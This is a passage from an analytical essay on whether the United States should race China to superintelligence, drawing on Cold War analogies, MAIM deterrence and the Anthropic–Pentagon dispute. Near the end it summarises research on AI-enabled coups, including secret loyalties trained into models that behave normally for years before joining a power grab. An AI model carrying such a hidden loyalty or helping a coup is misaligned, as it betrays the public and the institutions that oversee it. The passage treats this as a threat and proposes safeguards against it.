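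Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke surveyed Chinese policy for The Wire China in 2025 and found that most influential advisers were unconvinced that AGI was near and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Assessments from 2026 broadly agree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reported that Chinese officials were focused on wide domestic use that they could monitor and steer. Some Chinese computer scientists think this is the right priority. *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, a Chinese-language article, recommends "trustworthy and usable AI"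 as the main goal, with some work on AGI continuing in parallel.

Official Chinese publications now discuss superintelligence, mostly as a danger. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argued for putting safety first. That November, *Qiushi* warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. It suggests that some people near the leadership take superintelligence seriously, which is necessary for a race but not sufficient.

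Other advisers oppose slowing AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not limit it, according to *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* on the Russian site SIA. He would restrict only systems that might escape their design limits or change their own goals. His view supports the claim that China will not stop more than the claim that it is pursuing superintelligence.

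China's focus on adoption may not mean that it is uninterested in AGI, for two reasons. First, the focus may reflect a shortage of chips. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency, adoption and physical products, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of government policy. A company that can't buy enough chips for the largest training runs will work on efficiency whatever its ambitions are. Second, a country can pursue adoption and frontier research together. A 2026 article in The Wire China called it a misconception to infer from Beijing's interest in deployment that China doesn't take AGI seriously, and pointed to the strong new models from Moonshot and Zhipu.

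### What would tell the two readings apart

Most of the facts above fit both a country racing to ASI and one that mainly wants a more productive economy. Some observations would separate the two better:

| What to watch | Race to ASI | Adoption first |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce advanced chips | Beijing directs them to one or two labs for very large training runs | Companies spread them across many products and industries |
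| Official targets | Plans name a capability, such as automated AI research, or go quiet on the subject | Plans count users, factories and devices |
| Publication | Labs keep their best models and methods secret | Labs release models so that others build on them |
| An American slowdown | China speeds up to take the lead | China keeps to its own pace, or slows too |

China's published targets fit the adoption reading, but there are signs that it is becoming more secretive about AI. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs now seem to keep their best models proprietary, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Beijing told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. Neither is conclusive evidence of a race to ASI, since companies also stop giving models away when they need revenue, and a government can want to protect commercial secrets without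 planning to build ASI. Official silence doesn't settle the question either, because a government could keep an ASI project secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

The movement of chips would be more informative. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which proposes safeguards for a government-led American effort, recommends that intelligence agencies use electricity grid data to track how much power Chinese data centres consume, follow chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important researchers. If power use, chips and researchers were suddenly concentrated in one place, that would be hard to explain as an adoption policy. China's reaction to an American slowdown would be the best test of whether it "will not stop", but the United States would have to slow down first.

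At the end of 2026, the evidence supports a weaker claim than premise 1. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, at least one has named ASI as its goal, and the state supports the industry without having publicly adopted ASI as a national aim. Chinese labs will probably stay close to the frontier, and Beijing could direct them toward ASI if it adopted that goal. This is enough to worry a cautious American official, but it doesn't show that China would keep pursuing ASI if the United States stopped, particularly if Chinese labs pursue it partly because American labs do.

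### How belief in a race can start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a dangerous fiction, partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

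Suppose that Chinese leaders have no particular interest in ASI, and that American officials wrongly conclude that they are racing to build it. Washington then speeds up its own development, tightens chip controls and announces that it must win. In Beijing, advisers who thought ASI was a fantasy have to explain why the most advanced AI country treats it as decisive, and their colleagues who want more money for frontier research now have a much stronger argument. China spends more and publishes less. American analysts take both changes as confirmation that China is racing to build ASI, which has by then become true.

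In an ordinary security dilemma, each side reacts to weapons the other actually has, but here one side's belief about its rival's goal helps give the rival that goal. If the belief was wrong at first, the mistake is hard to discover because later evidence will support it. Forecasts can also contribute to this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predicts an AGI race between the United States and China without endorsing one, but officials in both capitals can read the prediction and prepare for it.

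It is hard to say how much of this has happened. American technology companies have promoted the race story, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents. But China came to see AI as a field of international rivalry on its own. Its 2017 plan described AI that way, and Yin Hejun, its science minister, has since called AI a new focus of competition between great powers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. The self-fulfilling account is more plausible for ASI, because Chinese officials had shown little interest in it when American officials and executives started talking about a race.

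### The Manhattan Project and the missile gap

American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. The Allies didn't find out until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one.

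The American project went on anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned around the end of 1944 because the original reason for building the bomb had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. By then the project had cost about $2 billion and acquired other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed its haste on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress.

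The case suggests that "will not stop" in premise 1 can apply to the side that is worried about its rival. If American intelligence agencies established that China had no ASI programme, the leading American companies would still face pressure from investors, customers and one another.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s came from overestimating the number of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1962 at the latest. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. Historians usually give the actual figure as four.

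The high estimates described what Soviet industry could produce if the government ordered it to, but many readers thought they described what it was producing. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans make similar errors about China, often mistaking the ambitions in its policy documents for achievements, and resources for usable capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

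Correcting the missile estimate didn't end the arms race. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap in 1960, and his administration learned early on that it didn't exist but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force through the 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. The American build-up was at most one cause of that expansion, since Moscow had other reasons, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

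Both cases involve overestimates, but a different historical case would teach the opposite lesson. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

### Waiting for certainty

Those who want liberal states to lead can accept this uncertainty and still object to waiting for proof of a race. Conclusive evidence that Germany had no atomic bomb came more than five years after physicists first warned President Roosevelt of the danger. If Germany had built one, a government that waited for proof would have acted too late. Roggeveen makes this point against those who dismiss the idea of a race, arguing that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He thinks it mattered less who came second or third during the Cold War.

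With AI, there could be even less warning. A company can train a dangerous model in a data centre that looks like any other. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, the decisive progress might take months, while chip factories and power stations take years to build. Anthropic argues along similar lines that the United States has only limited time to secure its lead.

The strength of this reply depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that China is racing to ASI, *W* the loss to the United States from holding back if China is racing, and *F* the loss from racing if China isn't. Racing has the lower expected loss when *pW* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *W*). If wrongly holding back would be nine times as bad as wrongly racing, a race is justified when the chance that China is racing exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad,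 the chance has to exceed 50%.

Advocates mostly worry about the harm of not racing if China is, and regard a false alarm as wasted money. Critics think a false alarm would do much more harm, because an unnecessary race could lead to unsafe AI and provoke the rival that advocates were worried about. They can add that the probability that China is racing isn't fixed, since American racing increases it.

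Governments have options between an all-out race and doing nothing. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he doesn't think this justifies accelerating towards systems that may be unsafe. A one-in-ten chance that China is racing to build superintelligence would easily justify protecting American models from theft and spending more on intelligence about Chinese labs, but skipping three months of safety tests would require much better evidence.

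## How much power a lead would give, and how the state behind would respond

How much the United States would lose by holding back while China raced depends on premise 2, the claim that whoever leads in AI gains very great power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a strong version of this claim in September 2026, telling an audience in Washington that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He said that even a defence budget of $1.5 trillion would then no longer protect the country, according to El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026).

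In Dallas the same day, Bessent argued that China could never get ahead because its companies copy American models. He compared them to a pupil who copies a classmate's homework and so never gets the higher mark. Both remarks can be true, but if copying keeps China close behind, it also keeps the United States from pulling far ahead, so neither country would gain the kind of power he warned about.

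Power on that scale would be a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as advantages great enough "to achieve complete world domination". Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt this definition in *Against racing to AGI*. This is a very high bar. The United States has outspent every other country on its armed forces for decades and still can't dictate terms to Russia or China, since either could destroy American cities in response. A lead in AI could help a country win customers, uncover a rival's secrets or win a war over Taiwan without giving it anything close to world domination.

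### From better models to military dominance

A state would have to go through four steps to turn a months-long lead in AI models into domination. First, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's models get further ahead of everyone else's. Second, those models design new weapons. Third, factories produce the weapons in large numbers. Fourth, the armed forces deploy them well enough to defeat the rival, including its nuclear forces.

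Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison leaves out the middle steps of this chain. If superintelligence made military progress ten times faster, which is slightly less than he expects, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the normal rate, the low end of the coalition's advantage over Iraq. By his figures, that war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. At the same rate, a six-month lead would equal only five years, though he argues in *Situational Awareness* that even a few months could be decisive if they separated roughly human-level systems from far smarter ones. But the coalition's lead consisted of weapons it already owned and had trained with. The US Air Force, for example, had been flying stealth aircraft since the early 1980s. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

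It is uncertain whether one country's models can pull far ahead of another's. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to imagine some level that would give a country dominance over any rival even one level below. It may be more likely that a country at level 30 would dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case the leader would need a very large gap. Large gaps are hard to open if each advance at the frontier takes more compute than the last, because a follower then needs less compute for its next advance than the leader does. A follower can also distil the leader's models or steal them. The paper puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level can withstand the most determined operations by well-resourced states.

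Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that China stayed only about six months behind between 2022 and 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country which fully automated its AI research could leap ahead, whatever the gap was beforehand. A large advantage in compute would help. Bessent predicted that by 2028 the United States would have 80% of the world's computing power and China 15%, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*. Perhaps the biggest open question about premise 2 is whether automated research would accelerate for long or soon run into diminishing returns, and today's gap doesn't settle it.

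New weapons also take time to test. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. AI could greatly shorten the design work, but someone would still have to build prototypes and find out how they fail. Cyberweapons are the main exception, since they need no factory, and Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down a rival's forces.

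The leader would need factories to make anything physical. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach one bomber an hour until 1944, even though the country had turned its industry over to war. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robot factories and to push economic growth into the tens of percent a year. But existing factories would have to build the first of those robots, and China has nearly a third of the world's manufacturing. The United States might therefore take longer than China would to turn a lead in models into weapons.

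These delays leave a lead intact but give the other state warning. If the United States reached superintelligence eight months before China, and each country then needed three years to design, build and deploy its new weapons, the United States would still have those weapons eight months before China. But by the time the American weapons were deployed, China would have had its own superintelligence for 28 months, and probably some idea of what was coming. It could use that time to steal designs, protect its forces or disrupt American production.

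Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for a leading state that wanted to dominate China or Russia, because it would have to destroy or intercept almost everything they could fire back, including missiles on submarines. Suppose a rival has 60 separate targets (silos, mobile launchers and submarines) and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and on average three would survive. With a 99% chance for each target, the probability of destroying them all rises to about 55%. Even a single survivor could be a submarine, and a Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles. The attacker also could never rehearse the whole operation to find out whether its real chance of destroying each target was 99% or 90%.

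Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage launchers in advance, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. None of this is clearly impossible. But the state behind could also use AI to hide its submarines, build decoys and harden its command systems. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear powers could probably keep a credible ability to retaliate even without leading in superintelligence.

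### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, doubts that the country that invents a technology gains the most from it. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, throughout their economies. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this was because the United States trained many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use across industries.

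In a 2023 article, Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces, using electricity as their main case. They found that such technologies have broad but slow military effects, and that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite this work as a reason to doubt that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance.

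If Ding is right, Beijing's emphasis on adoption is a sensible way to compete for power, and an American lead of some months in AI models matters less than Bessent suggested. Washington would gain more from getting its armed forces and industries to use existing AI well. The argument's weak point is that in all of Ding's cases people had to learn to use the new technology, which took decades. A sufficiently capable AI could write the software, redesign the production line and train the staff itself. That would speed up adoption in both countries, but more in whichever had the better model.

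RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) sets out eight scenarios, which differ largely in how centralised AGI development is. The United States ends up stronger than its rivals in only some of them. The scenarios can't show which outcome is likely, but they do show that premise 2 leaves out a lot between leading and dominating.

### The American nuclear monopoly

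Between July 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This was a bigger advantage than any current lead in AI, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bombs could do. The Soviet Union still gave up very little. It rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, though those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs, and he answered the blockade with an airlift of food and coal.

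Part of the explanation is that the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but wouldn't by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

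Stalin also began trying to end the monopoly at once. Two weeks after Hiroshima he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the Manhattan Project had passed on its secrets, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Some people in the West, including, for a time, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it could build a bomb. Truman would not start a preventive war, so the monopoly ended.

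Advocates of a lead can point to two differences between ASI and the atomic bomb. An ASI could improve both itself and the factories, whereas a bomb couldn't help design the next one. An ASI might also disable an army or a power grid without burning cities, which would make a leader more willing to use it. Advocates could add that the American atomic monopoly may have kept Soviet forces out of Western Europe, though nobody can test that. These are good reasons not to expect an exact repeat, but the monopoly is still strong evidence that a technological lead doesn't automatically become domination. Even with a monopoly, a leader needs enough weapons, a way to deliver them and the will to use them, and the United States didn't have all three before the Soviet Union got the bomb.

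### What a state would do when behind

Premise 2 could be dangerous even if it is false. If Chinese leaders believed that an American lead in ASI would put them permanently at Washington's mercy, they would have reason to do almost anything to prevent it. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reported that Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He also mentioned China's control of rare earths, metals needed for both chips and weapons, as a way to stop it. Gao is a commentator rather than an official, but his remarks fit the response that premise 2 would lead one to expect from the state behind.

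A state that was behind could spend more, steal models, cut off supplies, or sabotage or attack data centres. It could also change how it handles its nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI would threaten the nuclear balance even if it only seemed able to find submarines and mobile missiles. A government that feared losing its missiles in a first strike would keep them ready to launch at short notice and take ambiguous signals more seriously.

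The historical evidence on whether states attack their rivals' nuclear programmes is mixed. American officials considered striking China's in the early 1960s but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in 2025. But Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, while a state that attacked an American data centre would be attacking a country with thousands of them.

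### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Schmidt and Wang argue that this willingness to sabotage could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

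The argument combines premise 2 with the claim that no rival would trust the leader's promise not to use its new weapons. The most likely way to get that far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans. But a recursion would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and vulnerable to attack. It would also need chips from a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Rivals could therefore stop a recursion, and they would do so because the alternative might be permanent subjection.

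A state that was behind would first spy on the leader's project and sabotage it covertly, perhaps by hacking it. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A leading government that expected this response would see little point in starting recursive self-improvement.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that the rival acts to prevent the ASI from being built, rather than retaliating after an attack, so it can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. In reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that governments make the arrangement more stable by discussing which projects they would regard as intolerable, making clear how they would escalate, avoiding fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and gradually letting each other verify what the data centres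 are doing.

The critics include Wildeford and Delaney, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose objections appear in the institute's *Refining MAIM*. The table lists the critics' main objections and the replies from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| Critics | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wildeford and Delaney | AI improves in small steps, so there is no clear line at which to act | Fully automated AI research is such a line, and deterrence can also work with vaguer ones |
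| Abecassis (MIRI) | A recursion could reach ASI in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond | Most projections say months or years, and states could agree on earlier lines |
| Wildeford and Delaney | Attacks may fail, and the owner can hide, fortify or rebuild a data centre | Protecting a project against all forms of sabotage would take so much time and effort that it would fall behind |
| Rehman and colleagues | Giving up a project costs as much as losing it to sabotage, so the threat gives no reason to stop | Even a threat that fails slows the project and exposes the racer's intentions |
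| Rehman and colleagues | Threatening sabotage is coercive | Seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and sabotage is self-defence |

I would add... <br>

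## Whether a liberal leader makes the outcome better

A state that sabotaged a rival's data centres would do so because it didn't trust the rival's promises about how it would use a superintelligence. Advocates of liberal leadership think some states deserve more trust than others, because they believe a liberal leader would use the power of advanced AI better than an authoritarian one (premise 3).

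People who believe a liberal leader would make the outcome better usually rely on at least one of three claims. The first is that elections, courts and a free press keep a liberal government from the worst uses of its power. The second is that liberal states have better aims, so they would do less harm even if nobody could stop them. The third is that the builder's values shape the technology and the rules that other countries have to live with.

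One of these claims can be true while another is false. Victorian Britain had a parliament, independent courts and a free press, but they restrained the government much more at home than abroad. Britain ruled hundreds of millions of people in India and elsewhere who had no vote in its elections.

### Surveillance and the people who carry it out

The best evidence for the restraint claim comes from Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region where most Uyghurs live and where the government faces very little restraint. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and lists people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that grounds for suspicion included using a lot of electricity and avoiding the front door.

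The same year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin with figures for one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and put 706 in criminal detention. Beijing describes the training sites as vocational centres for preventing extremism.

Much of the platform was ordinary database matching, and it still needed a large police force. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 advertised police and security jobs in Xinjiang in the year to mid-2017. Anthropic claims that surveillance technology allowed repression there on a scale that people alone could not have achieved. The bulletin supports this, but the technology made the police more effective without replacing them.

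Advocates of a liberal lead worry that AI could next replace human informants and let a government watch everybody. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informants in 1989, which together made one for every 60 inhabitants. Amodei thinks a powerful AI could read all of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.

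Dictators have depended on human enforcers, who can refuse orders, but this check has been unreliable. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. That October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened within weeks. AI enforcers might remove any chance of security forces holding back as they did in Leipzig.

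Democracies, too, depend on people who refuse to cooperate. From 2001 the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the programme to journalists in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the collection was illegal, and Congress ended it. The press, the courts and Congress acted only after an insider broke the rules to reveal the programme. If AI systems had been doing Snowden's work, it might still be secret.

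China's AI exports could help other governments repress their people. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of unrest. American exports showed no such pattern. The imports also coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions, but they may not have caused it, since a government already planning a crackdown might buy cameras to carry it out.

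In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same four economists studied local governments in China. Protests led officials to buy more facial-recognition technology, and places that bought it had fewer protests afterwards. This is better evidence that the technology works as a tool of control. But companies in democracies have sold such tools too. The Israeli firm NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. Washington restricted the firm's access to American technology in 2021.

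### Aims abroad

Even if a liberal government treats its own citizens well, it may not treat foreigners well. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs*, argues that autocracy is an internal matter, and that people who worry about which country gets powerful AI should ask which country is aggressive. The article lists the Vietnam War, American-backed coups, the wars after 2001 and the capture of Venezuela's president, and concludes that China is more trustworthy abroad than the United States.

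That conclusion is premature, because a country's record of aggression partly reflects its opportunities. The United States has been able to send its forces almost anywhere since 1945, while China has only recently gained a similar ability. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. How a government treats people already under its power is also some evidence of how it would treat others who came under it.

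Still, the article identifies a real gap in premise 3. Political scientists have long found that democracies almost never go to war with each other but fight other kinds of states fairly often. An American lead might therefore be good for Denmark but worrying for Iran. Of the three claims, the one about aims has the weakest evidence.

### Whether the builder's values pass into the technology

Anthropic expects that whichever country builds the most advanced AI will pass on some of its political system through the rules that govern the technology. Evidence from China gives this some support. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot declined to discuss the Tiananmen killings.

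But DeepSeek had also published the model behind the chatbot. Within a month, the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer such questions. The internet is a larger counterexample. American researchers designed it to carry any message to anyone, and China built the world's most elaborate censorship system on the same protocols.

A developer's values probably last longer in a model that users can't modify. Most American frontier models run on the developer's servers, so a customer in another country gets the behaviour the developer trained into the model. But a company's values can differ from its government's, as they did sharply in the United States in 2026.

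### Amodei's limits on democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The ban he proposes on mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home follows from this rule.

He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and about AI that advises leaders on strategy, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", because both could help a democracy defend itself. He fears a drone army that a few people could command without anyone else's cooperation, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

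These limits would require new law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, but Amodei thinks it probably wouldn't stop the government from recording every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have listened to all those recordings, but an AI could transcribe them, combine them and estimate the loyalties of most of the population. He would support new civil-liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

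The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Amodei considers many of the same tools legitimate when democracies direct them abroad. It also notes that Anthropic supplies Claude through the data company Palantir, whose software helps US immigration officers find migrants. So Anthropic can keep within Amodei's limits and still strengthen agencies that other people consider a danger to liberty.

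### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two of these limits led to a public fight with the American government. Anthropic was already a willing military supplier. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

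The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop its objections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials had threatened to compel the company to hand over its technology and to blacklist it from defence work. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had excluded. The day before the deadline, Amodei replied that he could not "in good conscience accede", and his company said the Pentagon's latest wording had made almost no progress on the two exclusions, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). DW quoted him as saying that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current AI isn't reliable enough.

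Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety and blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as The Straits Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

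The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that they were irrelevant. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send it updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

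On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

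Both sides can claim to be defending democracy. If a company could decide which lawful orders the armed forces may carry out, unelected people would have a veto over officials who answer to voters. In his statement, Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions. But he also wrote that existing law doesn't cover what AI makes possible, which is why "all lawful purposes" might permit too much.

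The dispute supports premise 3 in some ways but is also a reason for caution. A company publicly refused its own defence ministry, took it to court and won one of two cases, which is hard to imagine in China. But the same government tried to ruin the company's business with the state over restrictions that resemble the limits a liberal state is supposed to observe. The restraint claim held up only in part, and two appeals judges were enough to change the result.

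### Institutions facing an AI-enabled coup

AI could also make liberal institutions easier to overthrow. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters and describe three ways AI would help them.

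A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it behaved normally for years in the army or the civil service and then took part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and break into other people's computer systems until the group was strong enough to seize power.

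An illegal order is more likely to be carried out if AI replaces some of the people who could refuse it. Suppose that an order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and that each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to three, the chance that all of them obey rises to 51%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so they are more likely to obey or refuse together, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

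As safeguards, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

Advocates of a liberal lead can reply that an authoritarian government has already concentrated power in this way, so a democracy with some risk of a coup is still the better choice. That is a sound reply, but the race itself may raise the risk, because a government in a hurry has reasons to merge projects, keep them secret and put a few trusted people in charge. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that the race could undermine democracy.

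The ruling in Washington also creates a problem for the safeguards, because the court counted restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude as part of the reason for calling the company a risk. A model needs the same kind of restrictions to refuse to help with a coup. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported a similar objection from 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They told the court that no company could keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

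### Democratic decline in the leading state

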